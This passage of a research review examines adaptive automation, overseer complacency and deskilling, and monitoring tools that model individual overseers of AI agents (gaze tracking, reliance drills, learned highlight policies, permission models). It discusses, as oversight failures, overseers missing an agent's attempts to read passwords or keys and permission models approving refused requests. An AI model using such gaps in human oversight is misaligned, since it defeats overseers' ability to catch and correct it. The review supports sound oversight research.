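If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average person with adaptive automation has a lower workload than about 69% of people without it. The equivalent figure for safety and awareness is about 62%.

These numbers do not measure how much adapting adds to ordinary automation, because Johnson pools comparisons with static automation and comparisons with no automation. In the 2009 experiment, adaptive aid lowered the workload rating by 18.7 points compared with manual work but by only 8.7 compared with static aid. Johnson's "adaptive" group also includes adaptable automation, in which the person starts the change.

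The paper omits much of what a reader needs to check the analysis. Johnson planned to report heterogeneity (how much the true effect varies from study to study) but gives no figures for it. The average of 0.50 could therefore come from 35 similar results or from a mix of studies with large benefits and studies with none. The paper also doesn't list the 35 studies or their individual results. All three printed confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be surprising if different numbers of studies measured each outcome.

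Johnson's sourcing also has problems. Two studies cited as evidence on workload are missing from the reference list, and another is listed with the wrong title and journal. Two links contain a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that a chatbot supplied them but does not show that the analysis is wrong. Johnson also describes a search that ran through August 2025, although the paper's conference ended on July 30. The text may have been revised afterwards.

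Johnson reports that triggers based on the person's state gave the strongest benefits, followed by event triggers, and that performance triggers gave the smallest and least consistent ones, but provides no numbers for this ranking. The ranking is plausible because people may resent or worry about a system that takes over when their performance drops. Johnson cites work by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or adaptable control. But in the 2009 experiment, workload ratings were lowest with a performance trigger. Until someone publishes the results for each study, the ranking is best treated as a hypothesis, and the pooled effects as weak evidence that adaptive systems usually help somewhat.

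### Army aviators and the handoff

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied how an adaptive system should transfer tasks and how much it should show about its decisions. Their US Army experiment can show whether some kinds of adaptation are easier to work with than others, but not whether adaptation reduces workload, because it had no manual or static condition.

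Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, each did four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They turned off warning lights, followed radio instructions, kept a drifting circle on target and managed fuel levels. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) note in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that non-pilots can easily do these tasks. Although the participants were experts, the work was much simpler than flying.

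The trigger was a model that scored the workload of each of 192 task combinations. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system chose a task to return to the aviator. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed color to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it.

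The researchers tested each type of handoff with two displays. The opaque display showed only the automation switches. The transparent one added a panel with the estimated workload and the limits, and gave some control over how the system made its decisions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more information from the effect of more control.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload and harmed multitasking and monitoring, that the opaque display gave better awareness, and that voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their results support only part of this. Each figure below is the average of two of their four conditions.

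| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Radio score | 54.7 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 69.2 |
| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Understanding what it means (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
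| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Self-rated workload was almost the same with both displays. Multitasking efficiency and warning-light scores were significantly better with the transparent display, the opposite of the published conclusion. The researchers had reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload, which may have caused the confusion. The main tests of workload and awareness are also doubtful. Each supposedly combined seven components, but the reported degrees of freedom fit a test of only one.

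On measures of awareness, the aviators did somewhat worse at understanding with the transparent display but much better at anticipation. Their ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly. These results do not justify hiding the system's reasoning by default.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. They were associated with much higher scores for understanding and for the radio task, although perception was slightly worse. But even the gain in understanding may be partly an artifact, because one of the questions asked which tasks had been automated, and that is easier to remember for someone who chose the handoffs.

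The evidence on trust came mainly from eye tracking, since the trust questionnaire showed no significant differences. While the fuel task was automated, aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on it with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust. But they had set the automation to score only about 80% on that task, so less looking could equally be complacency. The experiment did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes, which would have distinguished the two.

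### Does lower workload mean better oversight?

A lower workload rating shows that the job feels easier, but not what people do with the freed attention. In the 2009 experiment, participants used some of it to watch the map. Someone who approves every request from a coding agent without reading it also has a light workload, but catches no problems.

Teo and colleagues give several reasons why workload and performance can diverge. People can keep their performance steady by working harder, and they may do better under a higher load if they find hard work enjoyable and motivating. Measures of workload can also disagree. One person may show a strong change in brain activity and little in heart activity, while another shows the reverse. Teo and colleagues conclude that workload is a useful trigger for adaptation mainly where higher demands make performance worse.

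Reducing workload should help an overseer catch more problems if overload made them miss those problems. It will do little for overseer A, who misses attempts to read passwords or keys, if A doesn't recognize such an attempt even with plenty of time. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) advises designers to choose automation that supports the mental resources a task strains. A summary of an agent's log, for example, saves reading time but is little use to someone who can't tell which commands are dangerous.

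Situation awareness is closer to what we want from an overseer than reduced workload is. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. But an overseer can know exactly what an agent is doing and still wrongly judge it to be safe.

The 2009 experiment has a similar gap. It tested whether people noticed map changes in the simulated world, not whether they noticed the aid's mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues did not analyze target identification after the aid came on, because the software was then doing that task. To learn whether adaptive help improves oversight of the automation itself, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in its work and count both the mistakes people catch and their false alarms.

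Directing attention only where it seems to be lacking does not guarantee better results either. *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) compared a system that pointed people to whatever the task required with one that did so only when it estimated that they were not already looking there. The latter resembles the drone dashboard that leaves out readings the overseer has just checked. The researchers expected the adaptive system to produce the best performance, but their overall results did not confirm this. The more competent participants still trusted the system more when its help adapted to them.

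## Does adaptation prevent complacency and loss of skill?

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) measured complacency in a simple flight simulator by counting how many of the automation's mistakes participants caught. In three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, and participants had to catch it themselves.

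Participants missed most of the engine-monitoring software's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had relied on the software throughout.

### How much did ten minutes of manual work help?

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research program, gives detection rates for an experiment with the same design. The 18 participants, who were not pilots, caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. Those who then did the ten minutes of manual work caught about 62% afterwards. Those who kept the software on caught only about 30% just after the others returned to it. The gap narrowed over time.

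The participants had probably begun checking the gauges less often, rather than forgotten how to recognize a malfunction. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but only 32% of those the software missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes, which is very little time to lose a skill. Experience only partly prevented it, since eight pilots caught about 70% by hand and 55% when backing up the software.

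The 18-person experiment compared two rules for returning the task. One returned it to everyone at a set time, assuming that monitoring would have become poor by then. The other returned it only to people who had caught fewer than 57% of the failures so far. Both rules worked about equally well, but this is weak evidence about the value of measuring each person. The average was 35%, so most people in the second group probably fell below the threshold and got the same ten minutes as the first group. The first rule depends only on time, so an employer could use it without adaptive software.

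It is also unclear why the manual work helped. It may have renewed people's attention to the gauges or refreshed their memory of what a malfunction looks like. It may also have made them more willing to report one, but the 1993 paper gives no false alarm rates that would show whether it did.

Because the benefit faded, the researchers ran another experiment in which they returned the task twice. Detection improved after both returns, and they concluded that repeated returns could keep performance up for long periods. A higher standard of performance would require more frequent returns. But in a different experiment in the series, performance worsened as people switched more often between manual and automatic tracking, so a designer can't simply keep shortening the interval between returns.

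### The larger follow-up

Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) tested the idea again with 60 people in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. They mainly wanted to compare the original simulator software with a newer version, on both old and modern screens. Four groups, one for each combination of software and screen, took over the monitoring task midway through. A fifth group used the original software on the old type of screen and never took over the task.

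The return to manual control had no significant effect. The software version did affect monitoring, so details of the display may matter more than the earlier results suggested. Mustapha Mouloua co-wrote both the 1996 paper and this one, so an unfamiliar research team does not obviously explain the different result.

The original effect may still be real. If the five groups were equal in size, only 12 people kept the automation throughout. If individual detection rates typically differ from the group average by about 25 percentage points, an experiment comparing 12 people with 12 others would miss a real benefit as large as the original 27 points more than a quarter of the time.

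The effect also has some theoretical support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) describes a computer model of a person working with automation. The model reproduced both complacency and the effect of returning control from time to time. But Farrell and Lewandowsky built it to explain existing findings, so it can't substitute for a successful replication. Returning a task is a plausible remedy for complacency. One line of experiments was encouraging, but a larger test failed to confirm the effect.

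### Giving work back and taking it away

The 1996 system gave more work to people who were missing things, whereas most adaptive aids take work away. In the 2009 experiment with the drone and ground vehicle, for example, people who missed map changes got software that identified the drone's targets for them. In both cases, people then caught more.

These results are compatible because complacency tends to arise when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. A designer can reduce that competition by automating another task, or can return the neglected task to manual control. Which works better should depend on why the person is missing things. Returning a task to someone who is overloaded could make them miss more, while automating another task for someone who is bored could leave them even less involved.

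The two approaches differ more clearly in what people get to practice. Someone who takes back the engine gauges practices reading them, while someone who hands over target identification has more time for the map but stops practicing it. This hardly matters over a five-minute mission, but over a year it could determine who can still do the job when the software fails.

Some systems take over tasks when demands are high and return them in quiet periods. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) explains that the returned tasks are meant to prevent boredom, complacency and loss of skill. NASA's brain-wave loop also returns work when engagement falls.

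### Letting brain signals or the user decide

Bailey and colleagues tested whether that loop reduces complacency. Forty students did three 15-minute trials on a modified version of the same kind of simulator, and the researchers analyzed results from 36. Software corrected most abnormal gauge readings and lit a red warning light when it did so. If a reading went out of range without the light, the software had failed, and the student had ten seconds to respond. For half of the students, brain signals determined when the tracking task became automatic. The others were yoked controls.

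In a second experiment, 36 of another 40 students provided usable results. Half could automate the tracking task for ten seconds at a time by pressing a key, and the rest received automation on the schedules those students had set.

| Measure | Brain-triggered | Its yoked group | Self-chosen | Its yoked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software failures caught | 86.6% | 77.1% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| Display values recalled | 68.1% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
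| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fuel error (lower is better) | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |

None of the differences in the first experiment was statistically significant, including the one in failures caught.

The exception concerned people with high complacency potential, meaning attitudes that may lead them to check automation too little. The researchers measured it with a 20-item questionnaire about everyday automated devices and split the students at the middle score. After each trial the screen went blank, and students had to recall the values on five of the surrounding displays. Those with high complacency potential recalled 54.5% correctly, compared with 73.3% for the others. The gap came mainly from the yoked group, and the two kinds of student had similar situation awareness with the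 brain-triggered system.

This result suggests that the same adaptation may help some overseers and do little for others, but the evidence is weak. Each combination of system and complacency potential had only about nine people, and the researchers examined five measures. If the measures were independent, at least one would show an interaction this strong by chance about 7% of the time. The detailed results also don't include a significant direct difference between complacency-prone students who had the brain-triggered system and those who were yoked. And the result concerns recall of display values, while complacency does harm when people miss the software's failures.

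In the second experiment, students who controlled the automation rated their workload about 21% higher than their yoked partners did (the paper says 17%) and managed fuel significantly worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute both results to the added work of deciding when to ask for help. Students who used the key more often also tracked worse, but this may be because those who found tracking difficult had more reason to press it.

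The disadvantage of letting people switch the automation on themselves may depend on how long it stays on. In one of the experiments in Morrison's collection, each period of automation lasted two minutes instead of ten seconds, and people switched it on between 3 and 10 times per 20-minute session. In preliminary results, performance suffered slightly less when people controlled the switching than when the computer did. Ten seconds of automation may be too little help to justify the effort of requesting it. Most of Bailey and colleagues' students used the automation only about 7% of the time.

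In the second experiment, students also caught a smaller share of the software's failures when the software was more reliable. They caught 90.9% of failures when the software failed to handle 35% of the abnormal readings, and 79.6% when it failed to handle only 10%. A change to brain-triggered switching did not clearly restore the higher catch rate. More reliable software still leaves fewer problems overall. Out of 1,000 abnormal readings, the software and the student would both miss about 32 at the higher failure rate and about 20 at the lower one.

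### What happens when heavier automation fails?

Automation is heavier when it does more of the job, either by taking on later steps, such as choosing an action, or by leaving the person less say at a given step. An adaptive aid becomes heavier automation when it takes on more work because someone is busy. Eighteen experiments that compared lighter and heavier automation suggest that this may have drawbacks.

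Rank correlations summarize the results on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means an outcome always rises as the automation becomes heavier. The average correlation with routine performance was +0.51, so heavier automation usually helped while it worked. The correlation was −0.34 with performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 with situation awareness. Self-rated workload also tended to fall, although results were inconsistent across experiments and the average effect was not quite statistically significant.

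The harm seemed greatest when automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. Among the experiments in which automation did this, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured this outcome.

A tool that highlights a suspicious command helps the overseer of a coding agent analyze information, while one that recommends approval, or approves the command on its own, helps select an action. The experiments suggest that the second kind of tool will leave people less prepared to take over. If an adaptive tool switches from highlighting to approving whenever the overseer is overloaded, the overseer will be least likely to catch its mistakes at those moments. The 18 experiments compared different amounts of automation, not different rules for changing the amount, so they can't show whether brief periods of heavy automation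 do as much harm as constant heavy automation.

Laboratory experiments are also weak evidence about lasting loss of skill. When the automation fails during an experiment, people may do badly because they have lost track of the situation, not because they have forgotten how to do the task. Studies of professionals who have used automation for months or years are better evidence.

### Which skills do pilots lose?

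In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. They flew parts of a flight with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded when they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude.

The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though few practiced doing so without computer guidance. They had more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, and these deviations averaged 4,686 feet. On a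 comparable arrival flown by hand along a route programmed into the computer, they did so in 5 of 48 cases, and the deviations averaged 732 feet.

Their practice habits fit this pattern. To keep their skills sharp, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but left on the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. None practiced navigating with the older radio equipment used in the test. Turning off only the autopilot therefore gave them practice at steering but little at working out where they were or where to go next.

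Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20.0% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when pilots steered by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Watching the automation closely may therefore preserve some skill, although pilots who were already less skilled may have paid less attention.

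Hand-flying skills may erode more than this small study suggests. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills too. Neither study separates the effect of automation from other changes over a pilot's career. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group that had flown without automation.

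Cognitive skills are closer than manual skills to what most overseers of AI need. Someone who reviews an agent's commands needs little manual dexterity, but must keep track of what the agent is doing, anticipate what comes next and recognize when something is wrong.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centers had the software, the examination date determined whether doctors used it, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

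Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the roughly three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For comparison, a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials that the paper cites found that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it is in use.

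The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Those examined later were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change significantly (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these were rare, so the study could have missed a modest change.

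A commentary linked to the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result.

Workload is one such factor. The study included 795 examinations from before the introduction of AI and 1,382 from after it, some done with AI and some without. The actual later total was higher, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each center to give doctors time to get used to the software. If the same doctors were doing many more examinations, they may have been more hurried or tired. Comparison centers that had not introduced AI would have helped to separate its effect from other changes over the same months.

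Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less carefully when it was off. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that he suspected over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. A reminder might be enough for a doctor who has stopped searching carefully, but one who can no longer recognize a growth would need retraining. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations, with growths already in view, could help distinguish the two problems.

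The study also bears on whether returning work to people prevents loss of skill. The doctors worked without the software in nearly half of the later examinations analyzed. If AI did cause the decline, that much manual work was not enough to prevent it. However, the software was switched on or off by date, not in response to the doctor, so the study did not test adaptive automation.

### Skills that never develop

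The pilots and endoscopists had learned their jobs before relying heavily on automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who start with AI agents may never acquire the basic skills they need to judge the agents' work, because the agents do the tasks through which they would have learned. Experts can have the same problem outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

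An adaptive tool's record of a user's errors doesn't show whether the user has lost an ability or never had it. Some practice might restore overseer A's ability to recognize attempts to read passwords and keys if A once had it, but if A never learned what such attempts look like, more practice without an explanation may achieve nothing.

### Does adaptive automation protect skill?

Most evidence on deskilling concerns automation in general, and very few studies test whether an adaptive system preserves skill better than a static one. The claim that it does goes back at least to the early 1990s, but the experiments mostly measure how people perform during a session, not what they can do without help weeks later.

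One experiment in Morrison's collection comes closer. Twenty-four people did three simulator tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this over four sessions. After each return to manual control, they performed no worse than before, and on average 3.75% better. This is reassuring about short interruptions, but people are unlikely to forget a simple task in ten minutes, and the participants were still improving with practice.

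The question has received little attention. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 14 empirical articles on adaptive automation and sorted their content under 16 themes, which included workload, trust and personalization but not skill. They write, citing work by Sauer and colleagues, that adaptable automation helps people retain manual skills, but they give no measurements.

Adaptable systems could well preserve skill if people choose to keep doing the work. Saghafian and colleagues note that people tend to use automation sparingly when they control it, as most of the students in Bailey and colleagues' study did. But people also choose which parts of the work to keep doing, and the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study chose to practice steering but not navigation.

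### Help that arrives when someone struggles

An adaptive system can also leave people with plenty of manual work but very little of the practice they need. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 agent actions a week, 80 routine and 20 confusing. A static aid that explains a random half of the actions leaves 50 to review without help, about 10 of them confusing. An adaptive aid that appears only when the overseer is struggling, and recognizes this in 18 of the 20 confusing cases, leaves 82 to review without help, only two of them confusing.

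The adaptive aid leaves the overseer more unaided work in total, which seems better for skill. But almost all of that work involves actions the overseer could already judge, so they get much less practice on difficult cases. The usual plan of returning work to the overseer when demands are low has a similar drawback, since it provides practice mainly in quiet conditions and the overseer may have to take over in busy ones.

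Tailoring could concentrate complacency and loss of skill on one kind of problem. If a tool learns that overseer A misses attempts to read passwords and keys, it may highlight every such attempt. A should catch more of them while the highlighting works, but may still be unable to recognize one without it. If the tool later overlooks an attempt, A is unlikely to notice it, and this risk won't be visible in A's improved record.

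Help does not have to reduce learning. A highlight that explains why a command is dangerous might teach A to recognize the next one. Struggling without help is not always useful practice, particularly if nobody tells the overseer whether they were right. Where a mistake could do serious damage, preventing it may matter more than giving the overseer a chance to learn. The aid's effect on learning will depend on what it shows, when it appears and whether the overseer has to make a judgment first.

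No study appears to have tested this risk directly. To do so, researchers could spend several weeks training people to oversee an AI system. One group would get help when they struggled, another would get the same amount of help at unrelated times, and a third would get none. The researchers would then remove the help and give everyone new cases, both easy and difficult. If the first group did well during training but worst on the difficult cases afterwards, the well-timed help would have left them less skilled. A second test some months later would show whether the difference lasted.

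## How does a monitoring tool learn an individual overseer?

To tailor its help, a monitoring tool needs a model of the overseer, which might include what they have seen, tend to accept or are likely to miss. It can build this model from gaze, response times, approvals, overrides and performance on cases with known answers, although the data that are easiest to collect usually reveal the least about whether the overseer was right.

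### What a tool can record

Gaze shows where a person looked, for how long and in what order, so it can indicate whether they could have seen a piece of information, but not whether they understood it. Gaze and response times also depend on the screen. In *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, Wu and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of 28 people who watched four simulated drones and pressed a key when a reading became critical. Participants took 1.33 seconds on average to respond when the interface highlighted the reading, and 5.16 seconds when it did not. A tool that gives two overseers different highlights could therefore mistake the effect of the highlights for a difference between the overseers.

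Approvals and overrides show how often a person goes along with the automation, but someone who always agrees with a system that is usually right will look like a good overseer without checking anything. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI advice, uses more informative measures, based only on cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance is how often they don't switch when the AI is right.

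Suppose someone's first answer differs from the AI's in 40 cases, and the AI is wrong in 10 of them. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 6 of those 10, their over-reliance is 60%. If they keep their own answer in 9 of the 30 where the AI is right, their under-reliance is 30%. The log alone would show only that they switched in 27 of the 40 cases.

To calculate these rates, a tool needs a record of the right answer and of the person's answer before they saw the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants went through several steps, typically answering once before seeing the advice and again afterward. A coding agent's approval prompt shows the proposed command first, so the log contains no independent judgment to compare it with. Most of the experiments tested novices, and only two involved people with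 expertise in the subject or in AI.

Cases with known answers are the best evidence of what a person can catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes exercises that test whether people recognize mistakes in AI advice. But these results accumulate slowly. To collect 20 known cases in each of five categories, an employer would need to plant 100 errors. At one planted error per 50 actions, an overseer who reviews 100 actions a week would take almost a year to see them all. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to use data on gaze and approvals instead.

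### A simulated overseer of four drones

The drone dashboard designed by Klößner and colleagues relies on the overseer's gaze. Earlier work, such as *Augmenting Monitoring Performance during Multi-UAV Supervisory Control with Adaptive Displays*, had already used eye tracking to decide what to point out to someone supervising drones. Klößner and colleagues' software differs in that it learns when a highlight is worthwhile, using a simulated overseer.

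The simulation keeps two values for each of the dashboard's 32 readings. One is the actual value, and the other is what the user believes it to be. The two match at the start. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The software chooses which readings to highlight, based on the current readings, beliefs and highlights.
2. The drones' readings change, and the chosen highlights appear.
3. A gaze model assigns each reading a probability that the user will look at it next, and the simulator draws one reading at random using these probabilities.
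4. The user's belief about that reading becomes its actual value. All other beliefs stay as they were, so they become outdated as the drones move.

The software uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward after each step and gradually favors choices that lead to a higher total. The rule it learns for choosing highlights is called a policy. Klößner and colleagues trained theirs on 20 million simulated steps. Even at one step per second, a real person would need more than 230 days without a break to provide that much experience, which is one reason to simulate the user.

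The reward is always zero or negative. It is minus the weighted gap between the user's beliefs and reality, minus a fixed penalty for every highlight on the screen:

**R = − Σ w(a) × |actual(d, a) − believed(d, a)| − H × (number of highlights)**

The sum covers every reading a on every drone d. The weight w(a) is the importance of that type of reading, such as 100 for whether a rotor works and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. H is the penalty per highlight, which Klößner and colleagues set at 500.

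The penalty reflects a real drawback of highlights. In Wu and Feit's experiment, highlights raised the share of critical situations that people caught from 74.8% to 96.2%, but people looked less at the rest of the screen. They looked about half as often at the other readings that the researchers later asked them about, although their answers were not significantly worse.

### When is a highlight worth its penalty?

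Suppose a rotor fails and the user still believes it works. The actual value is 0 and the believed value is 1, so the error carries a penalty of 100 points per step. A highlight carries a penalty of 500 points per step, so it is worthwhile only if it spares the user several steps of false belief. The software must therefore look ahead, because every highlight initially loses more points than it saves.

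Whether the software should highlight the rotor reading also depends on how likely the user is to notice the highlight. Suppose the user has a 1 in 32 chance per step of looking at the reading without a highlight, and nothing else changes. Training counts each step's penalties 5% less than those in the step before. The expected total penalty without a highlight is then about 1,216 points. A highlight lowers that total only if it gives the user at least a 43% chance of looking at the reading in that step.

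Klößner and colleagues illustrate the trained policy with a drone that encounters dangerous wind just as its failed rotor starts working again. The policy highlights the rotor reading but not the wind speed. The simulated user looks at the wind speed anyway, then at the rotor. The user now has correct beliefs about both, so the policy removes the rotor highlight and does not highlight the wind speed, even though the wind is still dangerous. A simple rule that highlighted every critical reading for five seconds might have kept drawing attention to wind the user already knew about, and the user might have missed the change in the rotor.

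The example shows how the policy can avoid a redundant alarm, but the change it highlights is good news. Its reward formula penalizes a user who thinks a working rotor has failed exactly as much as one who thinks a failed rotor works, although the second mistake is usually more dangerous. The simulated user also understands a reading perfectly at a single glance. A real overseer may look at a wind speed without realizing that it is too high, but the simulation doesn't include this kind of blind spot.

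The results so far are qualitative and come only from simulated users. Klößner and colleagues report that the policy often highlighted critical situations or large gaps in the user's knowledge, but sometimes showed nothing when a highlight would probably have helped. They do not report how often each happened, or how many problems the policy would help people catch compared with a fixed rule. They plan to test the policy with real users.

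### Whose attention does the system model?

The gaze model behind the simulation predicts typical attention. To train it, Wu and Feit combined all their participants' gaze into one map of attention for each moment. If one participant habitually neglected the battery readings, the batteries would only have been slightly less prominent in the combined map. Most of the 28 participants were men, all were between 20 and 37, and most had never flown a drone, so the average may not fit professional overseers either.

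The model is also imprecise about highlights. Wu and Feit measured the share of people's attention that a highlighted reading received, which peaked at about 50% within the first second and then fell. TASED-Net, the existing video model that Klößner and colleagues adopted, missed the true share by an average of 11 percentage points. An error of that size matters in the rotor example, where a change from 50% to 40% reverses the decision. A model that Wu and Feit built specifically for highlights was off by about 5 points, so a more accurate simulation is possible.

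Personalization is therefore still an aim. With an eye tracker, the system could replace simulated glances with an overseer's real ones and track which readings that person had seen. Its predictions of how they would respond to highlights would still be based on the average participant. Klößner and colleagues note that their framework could use models that predict an individual's sequence of glances, but they have not yet tried this.

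Even an accurate model of an overseer may become outdated once the interface starts using it. *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022) points out that people change their behavior when an interface adapts to them, so data from a non-adaptive interface may no longer apply. In Wu and Feit's experiment, highlights appeared for a random half of the critical situations. If highlights instead appeared only when overseers had missed something, overseers might learn to wait for them and stop scanning. *MARLUI* addresses this problem by training a simulated user and an adaptive interface together, so that each adjusts to the other. The resulting interface also worked for real people, but mostly in tasks where the person already knows what they want, such as choosing items from a toolbar in virtual reality.

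### Estimating reliance from gaze

Gaze can also show whether someone checks the AI's suggestions before acting on them. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eye movements while an AI suggested alarms in a monitoring task. They trained a model to distinguish appropriate reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance from the way people verified those alarms. For example, an overseer who accepts a low-battery alarm without looking at the battery reading is probably relying on the AI too much, even if the alarm is correct. In a second study, the model reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people worked. A monitoring tool could use such a model to prompt someone who had stopped checking.

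This target is closer to good oversight than simple agreement is, because it can reveal approvals that were correct only by luck as well as mistaken ones. But an overseer can look at all the relevant evidence and still misjudge it.

A separate experiment suggests that it is much harder to infer from gaze whether a judgment is right. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people judged whether 12 claims were true. They received correct AI advice on four claims, incorrect advice on four and none on the other four. The researchers trained models on data from all but one participant and tested them on the person left out, which is the situation a tool faces with a new overseer.

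Most of the models used gaze to predict whether a participant's decision was right, and they were about 79% accurate. Participants were right about 79% of the time, so a program that ignored gaze and always predicted that the decision was right would have done just as well. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gaze carries robust information about whether a decision is right.

A better measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen right decision higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The gaze models trained on all three conditions had AUCs from 0.49 to 0.62, so they barely distinguished right decisions from wrong ones.

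The models did somewhat better at predicting whether people would rate a task as demanding. The best AUC was 0.69 with gaze alone and 0.68 with only background information, such as age, experience with AI and general trust in technology. Using both raised it to 0.79. Background information may therefore help a tool with a new user, but it reflects what similar people tend to report rather than the user's own behavior.

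The relationship between gaze and mental state also changed with the AI's advice. Sun and colleagues suggest that models should account for whether advice is present and whether it is correct. A tool can easily detect whether advice is present. If it could also detect incorrect advice, it could correct that advice itself, and there would be much less need for an overseer.

### Predicting what a user would permit

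Permission models learn from a person's decisions instead of their gaze. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, about 200 people imagined training a personal assistant and chose which data it could share with various services. They answered each request with "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". The researchers then tried to predict each person's "always" and "never" answers.

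One model combines two methods. A language model predicts a user's next decision from a description of the user and some of their past decisions. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, fills gaps using the answers of people who have answered similarly. If two users agree on most requests and one refuses to share a passport number, the other probably will too.

The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were approvals. The model improved on that baseline, but it allowed about 15% of the requests that users had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

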